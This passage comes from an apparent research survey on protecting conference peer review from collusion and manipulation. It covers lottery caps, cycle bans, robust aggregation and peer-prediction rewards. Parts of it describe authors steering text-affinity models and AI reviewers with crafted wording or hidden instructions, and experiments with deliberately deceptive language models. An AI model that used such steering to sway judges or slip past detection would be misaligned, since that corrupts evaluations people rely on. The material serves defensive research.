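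A cap on each pair's assignment probability also limits what a group can achieve. If a collusion ring targets k reviewer–paper pairs and the cap is q, the ring can expect to get at most qk of them, because expected values add even when the assignments are dependent. Ten members who each want one partner's paper can expect at most five successes with a cap of 0.5, and at most one with a cap of 0.1.

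Similarly, if m accomplices all want the same paper, the chance that at least one of them gets it is at most mq. With a cap of 0.1, three researchers who want to block a rival line of work have at most a 30% chance of placing one of themselves on a given paper. With a cap of 0.5, the bound is useless against two accomplices, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. The cap alone can't guarantee a lower chance, since a lottery could respect it and still pick exactly one of the two every time.

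Authors can also resubmit the paper to other conferences. If a friend has a 50% chance of being assigned the paper at each of three conferences, and the draws are independent, the chance that the friend gets it at least once is 87.5%. A cap of 0.5 therefore gives modest protection against a group willing to keep resubmitting. A lower cap gives stronger protection but loses more affinity.

The cap does little to stop two accomplices from getting the same paper. Two accomplices are more dangerous than one because they can outvote a single honest reviewer. If each has a probability of 0.5 of getting the paper, both might get it half the time. Jecmen and colleagues considered letting organizers limit the probability that any given pair of reviewers gets the same paper. They proved that finding the best lottery under such limits is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large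 case quickly.

They did find a fast method for a useful special case, in which organizers sort reviewers into groups, for instance by university, and never let two from the same group review the same paper. The program adds the constraint that each paper's probabilities sum to at most 1 within each group, and the drawing step uses loops that bring this sum to 0 or 1. With random groups of 15 at ICLR 2018, the constraint didn't reduce match quality any further than the cap of 0.5 already had. With three groups of 811, it reduced quality by another 0.9%. Real groups would probably reduce it more than random ones, because experts on a topic tend to cluster in the same departments. The method only works for groups the organizers know about, so it misses strangers who recruit each other online.

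### Banning review cycles

Another approach aims to stop reviewers from trading favors. If Ana reviews Ben's paper and Ben reviews Ana's, they form a *review cycle* of length two. In a cycle of length three, Ana reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Carla's, and Carla reviews Ana's. A cycle-free assignment has no cycles up to a chosen length.

Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021), in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*, show how often ordinary assignments create these opportunities. They drew samples from the ICLR 2018 data in which all reviewers were also authors and there were half as many reviewers as papers. Even with 900 papers, the assignment with the highest total affinity put 32% of reviewers and 15% of papers in a cycle of length two. For cycles of length up to four, the figures were 55% and 27%. Adding reviewers who were also authors put more papers in cycles, because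 more papers then had an author who could return a favor.

Finding the best cycle-free assignment is NP-hard even if only cycles of length two are banned, but in practice the ban lowers total affinity only slightly. In the same samples, the best assignment without two-cycles lost at most 0.8% of it on average. A faster approximate method removed cycles of length up to two, three or four with a loss of just over 3%, and took less than 30 seconds.

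AAAI 2021 penalized swaps between reviewers who had bid on each other's papers, but allowed them if the alternatives were much worse. Leyton-Brown and colleagues reran the assignment with and without the penalty and found that the penalty removed about 85% of these swaps and reduced the average matching score by only 0.01%. The score fell so little partly because the rule ignored the many more cycles between people who hadn't bid on each other's work.

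Jecmen and colleagues point out in their 2022 comparison that the ban leaves many kinds of manipulation possible. It does not stop a lone reviewer who wants to get a rival's paper rejected, or friends who return the favor at a different conference or in some way unrelated to reviewing. If only two-cycles are banned, three people can still arrange a three-cycle, and large rings can use cycles longer than any the organizers check for.

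A cap covers all of these cases because it applies to each match regardless of motive, but it only makes each match less likely, while a ban rules out certain swaps completely. To combine the two when Ana and Ben have bid for each other's papers, organizers can set the cap for one or both of those matches to zero and run the lottery as before. This prevents the swap without the difficult joint constraints, though doing it for every possible pair of authors would exclude too many reviewers. Randomness may also make members of a ring less willing to trust each other, because they cannot be sure a partner will be able to help.

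### Steering the text match

Conferences that distrust bids tend to rely more on text affinity, assuming it is harder to manipulate. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah tested this assumption on SPECTER, the embedding model that many machine learning conferences use to compute affinity from titles and abstracts alone.

One experiment used 3,218 accepted papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, pairing papers with reviewers who ranked 101st in affinity for them. A reviewer that far down would almost never get the paper by chance. The experiment simulated a colluding author and reviewer who could change only the wording of the abstract and the selection of publications in the reviewer's profile. In 25 trials where a person checked that the abstract still made sense, the reviewer rose into the top five 92% of the time. An automated version succeeded in 93% of 300 trials, and in 67% of trials when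 the reviewer started at rank 1,001.

The experiment left out load limits, conflicts of interest and competition from other people's bids, any of which could keep a reviewer ranked in the top five from being assigned the paper. But most papers get three to six reviewers, so a top-five reviewer still has a good chance of being assigned under a deterministic rule.

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether honest reviewers would notice manipulated abstracts. They gave 58 researchers two papers each to skim for ten minutes, without telling them the purpose of the study. Some papers had manipulated abstracts, and the others had abstracts that a language model had only paraphrased. None of the participants suspected manipulation, but in their 116 short reviews they called 24.2% of the manipulated abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6.3% of the others. They also called more of the manipulated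 abstracts incoherent (25.8% against 14.6%), but the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

The test probably overstates how visible a real attempt would be, because nobody had checked the manipulated abstracts and the questions drew attention to the abstract. Even at these rates, complaints would be poor evidence of manipulation. If 1% of papers had manipulated abstracts, only about 4% of the papers that drew a complaint of inconsistency would be manipulated.

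Prevention therefore looks more promising than catching people afterwards. Attempts succeeded less often when reviewers had to keep more publications in their profiles, and when the system averaged affinity over all of a reviewer's publications instead of using the single best match. With profiles left unchanged, 32% of attempts reached the top five under averaging, compared with 49% under the best-match rule. Both defenses can hurt honest reviewers who have changed fields or are expert in only one of the topics they have published on. Hsieh and colleagues suggest a compromise, such as using the 75th percentile of a reviewer's affinities, and also recommend randomized assignment. They told the organization running the affected conference platform about the problem before publishing. The platform has since introduced safeguards, which a major AI conference has used.

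### What the cap still guarantees when the scores are wrong

The cap holds even if a manipulated model produced the affinity scores. In the linear program, the scores appear only in the total to maximize, while the cap is a constraint that every solution must satisfy. Even a ring that wrote every score itself would have at most probability q of getting any particular match. The bounds qk and mq hold for the same reason. By contrast, the bid predictions of Wu and colleagues lose their protection if submitters can manipulate the text affinities behind them.

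The promise of well-matched reviewers no longer holds when the scores are manipulated. Suppose Carla's paper needs one review and the cap is 0.5. Ana's true affinity for it is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.8, so the lottery chooses between them and the expected affinity is 0.85. Dev, Carla's accomplice, has a true affinity of 0.2, but he and Carla manipulate the model into giving him 0.95. The lottery now chooses between Dev and Ana. The cap still limits Dev to a 50% chance of getting the paper, but the true expected affinity falls by about a third, to 0.55, while the figure the organizers see rises to 0.925. The 90.8% that Jecmen and colleagues measured is also a share of the computed affinity, so it reflects the quality of the matches only if the scores haven't been manipulated.

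The cap also sets no minimum, so Ana's chance of reviewing Carla's paper can fall to zero. To avoid Ana, Carla can try to word her abstract so that Ana's affinity drops, or she can falsely declare a conflict of interest. AAAI 2021 checked suspicious declarations by hand and removed those it found unjustified. One user had declared conflicts with 57 people who had not declared one in return.

Organizers can undermine the guarantee by letting a model decide which pairs look suspicious and set their caps, because a submitter who can influence the model can raise her own cap. They can also undermine it by letting area chairs replace reviewers by hand, as ICML allows, because those replacements bypass the lottery. Separately, a person who controls three reviewer accounts can have up to a 3q chance of getting a paper.

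A cap on the chance of getting a chosen reviewer can only work if there are several possible reviewers. AAAI's AI reviewer read every paper, so every author knew in advance that it would read theirs. A conference could run several models and draw one at random for each paper, but this would help only if wording that sways one model often fails to sway the others.

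## Theory and data on combining scores from reviewers and models

A conference needs an *aggregation rule* to combine reviewers' scores for a paper into one number. The rule can be *strategyproof*, meaning that reviewers gain nothing by misreporting their scores. It can also be *robust*, meaning that a few corrupted scores cannot move the result far, regardless of who corrupted them or why. A submitter who sways an AI reviewer through her submission doesn't report a score herself, so only robustness limits what she can gain.

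### How many bad scores each rule tolerates

Suppose five reviewers honestly give a paper 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and somebody then changes the lowest scores to 10. The trimmed mean in this table drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three.

| Scores changed to 10 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4 |
| One | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5 |
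| Two | 6.8 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Three | 8.0 | 8.3 | 10 |

A rule tolerates a given number of corrupted scores if its result always stays within the range of the honest ones. The mean tolerates none. A trimmed mean tolerates as many as it drops from each end, which is one here. The median tolerates any number below half, which is two here, but with three corrupted scores it does worse than the other rules.

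No rule can do much better than the median. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a study of panels of language models, points out that a corrupted majority can imitate any verdict, so the right one can no longer be identified from the scores alone. The trimmed mean also requires guessing the number of bad scores, and it keeps bad scores if the guess is too low or discards good ones if it is too high.

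Acharya and colleagues prove that if scores have no limits, a single corrupted judge can bias the mean without limit, however large the panel. On a form that only accepts 1 to 10, one of five reviewers can move the mean by at most 1.8 points, though that would still decide many borderline papers. When the experiment injected scores far outside the scale, the mean's typical error reached about 4,951, against 9.2 for a robust rule. When the corrupted scores were randomly extreme but stayed on the scale, the robust rule's advantage was about 19%.

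The median's protection against bad scores is also easy to overstate. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework for checking medical answers, takes the median of five model jurors and claims that if two are bad, the result equals the median of the other three. This is true only if the two bad scores fall on opposite sides of that median. If the good scores are 3, 4 and 5 and both bad ones are 10, the median is 5, not 4. Two bad jurors cannot push the result outside the range of the good scores, but they can move it to the highest or lowest of them.

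When nobody is cheating, the median is less accurate than the mean. If five reviewers make independent errors that follow a bell curve, their median is about as accurate as the mean of three and a half reviewers. The median also ignores information that readers would want to use. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) gives the example of one paper with scores of 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another with 8, 8, 9 and 8. Both get an 8, although the only reviewer who scored them differently strongly prefers the second. Cases like this motivate the paper's consistency condition. It proves that no continuous rule can be strategyproof if it meets this condition and another called consensus. Roughly, if every change in a score moves the result a little, a reviewer can exaggerate to move it further.

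In a small panel, one missing score can remove the median's protection against a bad score. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, uses the median score of three model judges but excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. If that leaves two judges, it averages their scores, so one bad score that the median would have tolerated can distort the result.

### What the median promises a reviewer

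*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) contains the classic result on strategyproofness. It assumes *single-peaked* preferences, meaning each reviewer has a favorite final score and likes the result less the further it moves from that score in either direction.

Suppose Ana thinks a paper deserves a 4, and the other two scores are 5 and 7. Under the mean, an honest 4 gives 5.3 and a dishonest 1 gives 4.3, so exaggerating brings the final score closer to the 4 she wants. Under the median, both give 5. She can move the median only by reporting more than 5, which takes it further from 4. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) use this argument in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* to show that the median is strategyproof for reviewers who want each paper's final score to be close to their own.

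Moulin also shows that every strategyproof rule that is efficient and treats reviewers equally takes the median of the reviewers' scores and some fixed ballots. A rule is efficient if no other result would suit someone better without suiting someone else worse. The organizers choose the fixed ballots in advance, and there must be fewer of them than reviewers.

Fixed ballots are useful when the organizers expect manipulation mostly in one direction. With five reviewers, three fixed ballots at 1 and one at 10, the median of all nine is the reviewers' second-lowest score. This rule withstands three scores pushed up but only one pushed down, while the plain median withstands two in either direction. It therefore suits a conference that worries more about authors flattering AI reviewers than about rivals giving unfairly low scores. It also penalizes papers on which honest reviewers disagree.

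Moulin's theorem does not rule out inflated scores from a reviewer who wants a paper accepted regardless of its quality. Suppose Ben has agreed to help Carla's paper, which he thinks deserves a 3. His favorite result is now a 10, so his best report is a 10. The theorem still holds, but it only shows that Ben does best by reporting the result he *wants*, which is no longer the one he thinks is right. If the other scores are 4 and 5, his honest 3 would give a median of 4, while his 10 gives 5. He can't raise the median any further, but 5 might be enough to get the paper accepted.

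If Ana's paper competes with the one she is reviewing, she wants the rival to end up with a 1. Taking the median limits how far her low score can pull down the result, but only an impartial rule, such as a partition, removes her reason to give it.

### When one text moves several scores

If a paper has human scores of 4 and 5 and one AI score, the median stays between 4 and 5 however high the AI score is. But if the conference replaces the human who gave the 5 with another model, and the paper's wording pushes both models' scores to 8, the scores are 4, 8 and 8, and the median rises to 8.

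Both panels have three scores, and the median of three tolerates one bad score. But the submitter needed only one piece of text to corrupt two. When we count how many corrupted reviewers a panel can tolerate, we therefore have to treat all the AI reviewers that the same text can move as one reviewer, either wholly sound or wholly corrupted. If all the AI reviewers might move together, the plain median protects a paper's score only when human scores outnumber AI scores.

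The guarantees of Acharya and colleagues assume that judges fail independently. Suppose each of nine AI reviewers is corrupted on 10% of papers. If the failures are independent, five or more reviewers, enough to corrupt the median, are corrupted on the same paper less than once in a thousand papers. If all nine are corrupted on the same papers, the median fails on 10% of papers, as often as a single model would.

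A simple defense is to combine the AI scores into a single score before taking the median with the human scores. If two human reviewers give a 4 and a 5, the final median then stays between 4 and 5 even if eight models all give a 10. The conference still gets any accuracy the extra models add to the AI score.

### The effective number of scores

That extra accuracy is usually small, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n scores have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

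n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent scores would. This is the *effective number* of scores. Eight scores with r = 0.3 give 8/3.1, or about 2.6. A hundred give about 3.3, and no number of scores can exceed 1/r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors were among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% if the errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the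 same kinds of task.

Some of this correlation may arise only because certain items are hard for everyone. In the working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, which covers 27,842 items, Zinner (2026) found that models' tendency to fail together almost vanished after an adjustment for difficulty. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall from independent voting. The two findings may well be compatible, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much *people* disagreed, while an adjustment like Zinner's can count an item as difficult simply because models get it wrong. The distinction matters little for a conference, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error, whatever its cause.

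Acharya and colleagues extend their guarantee to correlated judges, where it holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(β²m). Here m is the effective number of judges and β is a margin smaller than one half. Since β² is less than a quarter, this bound is positive only if m exceeds four. At the correlations they measured, between 0.45 and 0.53, m stays below 2.3 for a panel of any size, so the bound is negative and provides no guarantee.

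A conference shouldn't use the effective number to count how many AI reviewers a submitter would have to sway, because researchers estimate r from texts that nobody wrote to influence the models. Eight models could have unrelated errors on ordinary papers, for an effective number of eight, and still all add three points for the same flattering phrase. Conversely, two models could share most of their errors on ordinary papers while only one of them follows instructions hidden in a paper. Zinner's results hint at such a gap, since correlations were close to zero after the difficulty adjustment, yet a severe conflict between instructions made joint failures about 4.3 times as common. To measure joint manipulability, a conference would have to alter the same papers in the same way and count how many models' scores change. Experiments on whether manipulation transfers between models address this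 directly.

### Eight models on 1,404 papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on honest errors in peer review. Wei and colleagues had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with the human record at four stages: independent review, rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision.

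The individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as human errors. If human errors were independent and each model were as accurate as one human, the range of 2.4 to 3.0 would imply a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the models' errors.

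Even with all eight reviews pooled, the models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This doesn't mean that their reviews were worse overall, because a second group of humans would also have missed some of those weaknesses, and the main measure didn't count problems that only the models found, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026).

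When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but matched the human ratings no better. A chair might mistake this agreement for confirmation that the ratings were right. Discussion could also make manipulation easier, because a model swayed by the text might influence models that the text alone did not. It therefore seems wise to finalize each AI score before any model sees another's review.

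Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on those same human reviews. The whole study is similarly limited because it measures agreement with human judgments, which are often wrong.

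### Does mixing model families help?

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies, and Acharya and colleagues provide some support for it. With 30% of scores corrupted, a committee of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 on one benchmark, compared with 1.55 for a single model 18 times the size of all three combined. But the experiment corrupted each model's scores separately, so we can infer little from it about a text that distorts all three models' scores at once.

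The evidence on making models' honest errors more independent is mostly discouraging. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different ones (about 0.44 against 0.39), and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, finds that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differ. A conference that picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than it expects. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more diverse models and prompts that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's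 scores.

A panel of models from different families can also entirely miss a difference that human experts detect. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams writing creative proposals, human experts' scores differed clearly between teams that received AI help early and teams that received it late (0.59 standard deviations). Scores from ten models from five families, using the same rubric, showed essentially no difference (−0.08). The models' scores were consistent with each other and correlated at 0.61 with the human scores, so neither check would have revealed that the models missed this difference.

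Low agreement isn't a good sign in itself either. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that different models' ratings of 150 papers had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.66. Some models rated 80–99% of the papers weak accept or better, and others only 7–17%. If a conference assigned such models at random and used their raw scores, a paper's acceptance could depend on which models reviewed it. Organizers should at least put the scores on a common scale first, for example by converting each model's scores to percentiles.

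Mixing model families may still be worthwhile as a defense against manipulation. If a phrase sways one model but not another, their disagreement can alert a human. How often this happens has to be measured separately, because it can't be inferred from how the models' errors correlate when no one is trying to manipulate them.

More sophisticated aggregation could also help a little. *CARE* (2026) describes a method for estimating hidden factors that affect several models at once, such as a shared preference for a certain style. Adding decorative formatting or fake citations to answers changed its combined scores less than those of the methods it was compared with. But if a new trick raises every model's score exactly as real quality would, no formula can distinguish the two from the scores alone. In Kohli's tests, the established weighting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11%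 of the gap between actual and independent voting. One of them, which estimates each model's reliability partly from its agreement with the rest, did worse than a simple majority on the main dataset. Such a method could be dangerous under manipulation, because models swayed by the same text will agree with each other and look reliable.

### How much weight to give the AI scores

A conference can fix the total weight of the AI scores in advance, so that adding models doesn't increase their combined influence. Suppose a paper has three human scores and eight AI scores, and its wording raises every AI score by four points. If all eleven scores count equally, the AI scores have 73% of the weight and the average rises by 2.9 points. With the AI weight fixed at 20%, the average rises by 0.8 points.

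If no one manipulated the models, giving them 20% of the weight would probably be too low. If the eight models together are as informative as 2.6 independent human reviewers, and their errors are unrelated to those of the three humans, the most accurate average gives the models 2.6/5.6, or 46%, of the weight. At that weight, the same wording would add 1.9 points. The right weight therefore depends on how often submitters will manage to sway the models, which the organizers can't know in advance.

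Some evidence favors giving AI reviews considerable weight. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure the study could construct. Results from Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Paper Reviewer* project were more mixed. Per comment, three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but 82–86% of their comments were correct, compared with 92% of the human's. Both studies assess written reviews, which can be useful to an area chair even if the attached scores are easy to manipulate. A conference could therefore consider the text of an AI review fully while giving its score very little weight.

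Another option is to use the lower of the human median and the AI score, so that the AI score can lower a paper's result but never raise it. This is Moulin's rule for two ballots, with one fixed ballot at the bottom of the scale. A submitter who sways every model can do no better than the human median. But under this rule it matters more if the models score harshly even without manipulation. Without rescaling, a model that rates only 7% of papers weak accept or better would determine the scores of most papers.

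## Theory and trials of rules that reward honest reports

The rules described so far limit what reviewers can gain by lying but don't reward careful reading. A conference could reward accuracy if it knew what each paper deserved. *Peer prediction* is meant to work without that knowledge by using other reviewers' reports.

### Paying reviewers to predict each other

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) sets out the basic method and discusses academic reviewing as one use for it. A reviewer reports only her own opinion. The system works out what somebody with that opinion should expect a second reviewer to say, then scores this forecast against the second reviewer's actual report. The score comes from a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives people the highest average score when they forecast what they believe. One such formula is the logarithm of the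 probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's report.

Suppose half of all papers are good, and a careful reader judges any paper correctly 80% of the time. Ana reads a paper and likes it. If Ben reads it carefully too, he will like it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The system therefore forecasts a 68% chance of an "accept" from Ben if Ana reports "accept", and 32% if she reports "reject". Her scores are:

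| Ana's report | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (honest) | −0.39 | −1.14 | −0.63 |
| Reject | −1.14 | −0.39 | −0.90 |

Honest reports earn 0.27 more on average. The organizers can add a fixed sum so that nobody owes money, and scale up the scores until this difference makes up for the effort of careful reading.

The calculation assumes a *common prior*, meaning the system and all the reviewers agree on how many papers are good and how reliable reviewers are. Suppose Ana dislikes a paper but thinks Ben has a 70% chance of accepting it anyway because its authors are famous. An honest "reject" now earns her −0.91 on average, while a dishonest "accept" earns −0.61. People who know they hold a minority opinion therefore have a reason to hide it.

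Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, addresses this by also asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of reviewers call a paper flawed and the average prediction was 20%, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or 0.41, even though most reviewers disagree with it. Someone who holds an unusual opinion should see her own view as some evidence that the opinion is more common than people think, so she expects an honest answer to score well. But Prelec's method relies on a large group of respondents, and a conference paper has three or four reviewers.

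Even with a common prior, honest reporting is only one equilibrium. Accepting every paper unread is another, as it is under a simple bonus for agreement. In this example, two reviewers who do that score −0.39 every time, while two careful ones average −0.63, so reviewers score higher in the uninformative equilibrium than in the honest one, and do no work.

### Cheap signals and spot checks

Reviewers can exploit such a rule without filing identical reports. They can agree just as well by all basing their reports on something easy to see, such as whether the abstract is well written. A conference could discourage this with spot checks, in which a trusted expert also reviews a random sample of papers. Reviewers whose reports the expert checks earn a bonus for matching the expert, and the rest get a flat payment.

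*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that it can be a mistake to combine spot checks with payments to unchecked reviewers for agreeing with each other. It proves that, under fairly natural conditions, the combined scheme needs at least as much checking to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone as spot checks alone need to make honesty each reviewer's best choice whatever the others do. The paper reports that this holds for every known peer-prediction method that works without the organizers knowing the prior.

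Suppose Ana values the bonus at 100 and avoiding the effort of careful reading at 3. Reading carefully raises her chance of matching a perfect expert from 50% to 80%, so with spot checks alone, careful reading is worth the effort once the conference checks 10% of reviews. Now suppose that when a review isn't checked, she gets a bonus of 100 for agreeing with Ben. Two careful reviewers agree 68% of the time, but two reviewers who both go by the polish of the abstract always agree. The conference has to check about 56% of reviews before honesty leaves both of them better off than this shortcut. For the 90,822 reviews at ICML 2026, that would mean about 51,000 checks instead of 9,100.

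Peer prediction looks better if reviewers don't coordinate. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes measuring a method by the amount of spot checking that would do equally well, from 0 for random payments to 1 for checking every task. In the example, if Ben is careful, reading carefully raises Ana's chance of agreeing with him from 50% to 68%. The agreement bonus therefore motivates her as much as checking 60% of reviews would, and it takes no expert time.

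A lot depends on how easily reviewers can find a shared shortcut, and language models have made one much easier to find. Two reviewers who paste the paper into the same chatbot will tend to agree without speaking to each other. Spot checks also have a weakness in peer review, since the expert's opinion is only a better-informed guess at what the paper deserves.

### Letting a language model compute the reward

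Early methods worked with simple reports such as ratings, because they required the probability of each report. A language model can estimate the probability of a whole text, which makes it possible to reward written answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate judge model, which may be much weaker, then estimates the probability of one answer, t, both with and without seeing another answer, s. The model that wrote s earns

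log Pr(t given s) − log Pr(t).

If seeing s raises the judge's probability for t from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Each model's score is the sum of these rewards over all the other answers and all the judges.

This formula removes the advantage of saying the same thing every time. If every reviewer accepts every paper, the judge can predict their reports without help, so each earns 0. Two careful reviewers from the earlier example earn about 0.07 on average. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this by showing that, if everyone shares a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected reward. The proof uses the fact that the expected reward equals the *mutual information* between two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting or withholding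 part of an answer cannot increase mutual information.

But the theorem assumes that participants can only transform their own private answers, and a shortcut brings in a different signal. If half of all abstracts are well written and both reviewers report on the writing instead of the paper's quality, they earn 0.69 each, ten times the honest reward. Letting the judge read the paper should help, because a judge that detects how polished the abstract is can predict both reports. But it would have to detect every shortcut the reviewers might use.

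The second theorem drops the common prior. It assumes instead that everyone's beliefs come from the same population and don't differ too wildly. With enough participants and judges, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying. The required number of each is

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where I₀ and L₀ bound how far beliefs can vary, |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a six-point rating scale with I₀ + L₀ = 1 and both ε and δ at 0.1, this comes to about 680 participants and 680 judges. One step of the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would push the number higher still. Either way, the theorem says nothing useful about a paper with four reviews.

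The experiments used far smaller groups and still found a benefit. In one, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well under peer prediction, without using the correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the judge had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on quality scores assigned directly by a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

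In another experiment, copies of the same model answered honestly or deceptively. Peer prediction got better at separating them as the judge became weaker relative to the participants, and it still worked when the participants were 100 times the judge's size. Models that scored the answers directly did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge is less able to work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the answer it sees, and a misleading answer makes its prediction worse than it would for a stronger judge.

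The pattern has many exceptions. When one honest and one deceptive copy competed, the honest one scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models, and one of the best results came from a judge larger than the participants. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, peer-prediction scores correlated negatively with correctness (−0.16), while direct scores from a judge of that size correlated positively (0.24). The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.66 across science and technology domains to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Judging a paper's significance may well be more like answering the humanities questions than the mathematics ones.

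The theorems cover only one participant lying at a time. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter judge, a single deceiver lost, but groups of two or three won. A much smaller judge did better against a deceptive majority, though some comparisons still favored the deceivers.

### Asking whether two reports share a source

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) replaces the probabilities with a simpler question, in which a model judges whether two texts describe the same source, such as the same paper. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model identifies correctly, plus the share of different-source pairs it identifies correctly, minus one. A model that gets 90% of the first and 80% of the second right gives a score of 0.7, and guessing gives 0. The score is a lower estimate of *total variation* information, which can never exceed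 1. The method doesn't need a model's internal probabilities, so it works with any commercial model.

Each participant's payment is the sum of its scores with the others, and the evaluating model's payment is the sum over all participants. As with mutual information, a participant cannot raise its expected score by distorting what it knows. Robertson and Koyejo conclude that honest reporting is the best choice whatever the others do. Their result applies only to strategies that rework a participant's own information, so it doesn't cover reviewers who coordinate on a shortcut.

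They prefer a bounded measure because of their main theorem, which limits how much shared information anyone can reliably certify from N pairs of reports without assumptions about how the reports are distributed. For ordinary mutual information, the ceiling is log(2kN²), where 1/k is an extra allowance for error. With 100 pairs and k = 10, that is 12.2, and raising it by one unit requires about 65% more pairs. For total variation, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is almost the maximum possible. The bounded measure therefore avoids this limit, but the theorem doesn't prove that it catches cheats.

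Robertson and Koyejo tested the bounded measure on ten kinds of translation, summarizing and reviewing tasks, with about 30 ways of writing each text. Some writers were faithful to the source, and others misrepresented it or made little effort. The measure gave faithful texts clearly higher average scores in all ten domains. When the same model was asked which of two texts was better without seeing the source, faithful texts scored clearly higher on average in only four domains.

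Peer review was the hardest domain. The measure ranked a pair of faithful reviews above a pair with one unfaithful review just 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the other nine domains the figure was 70–77%. The measure may also have partly rewarded resemblance to the style of the one model that wrote all the artificial reviews. That model's faithful reviews averaged 0.90 and its low-effort ones 0.89, but the reviews by ICLR's human reviewers averaged only 0.82.

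Robertson and Koyejo also applied four superficial changes to one set of summaries. The measure's success rate fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, while that of direct judging with access to the source fell as low as 54%. They did not test participants who adapt to the measure, for instance by packing a text with details from the source, useful or not. A reviewer could easily do this by repeating the paper's own claims and numbers.

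### When models write the reports and compute the reward

Qiu and colleagues' theorems require the judge to report accurate probabilities. In principle, the scheme encourages this by rewarding the judge too, but the experiments didn't use that reward and relied on fixed judge models, which don't respond to rewards. With a fixed model, the guarantee depends on how well the model estimates probabilities and whether anyone can distort its estimates. If a reviewer finds wording that makes the judge raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.4, her reward doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, although she has revealed nothing more about the paper.

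Submitters can also distort the rewards so that a sound reviewer does worst. Suppose Carla words her paper so that most AI reviewers praise it, but one is not swayed and criticizes it. If the judge hasn't read the paper, praise in one review helps predict praise in the others, so the swayed reviewers earn more than the sound one. If the judge reads the paper and the wording sways it too, it already gives praise a high probability before seeing any reviews. The swayed reviewers then earn little, but the critical review might lower the judge's probability that another review is favorable from 0.8 to 0.6, which lowers its author's reward by 0.29.

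AI reviewers that run on the same model create a similar problem without any manipulation. Their mistakes are correlated, as Kohli's panel of nine models showed, and the formula counts a shared mistake as shared information. Peer prediction rewards also influence an AI reviewer only if someone uses them to train or select it. Human reviewers do respond to rewards, but the easiest way to earn them might be to ask a popular model for its assessment.

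For these reasons, peer prediction seems better suited to comparing models under controlled conditions than to paying reviewers. A conference that wants to reward careful reviewing should probably rely mainly on spot checks by human experts who haven't seen the other reviews.

### Asking authors to rank their own papers

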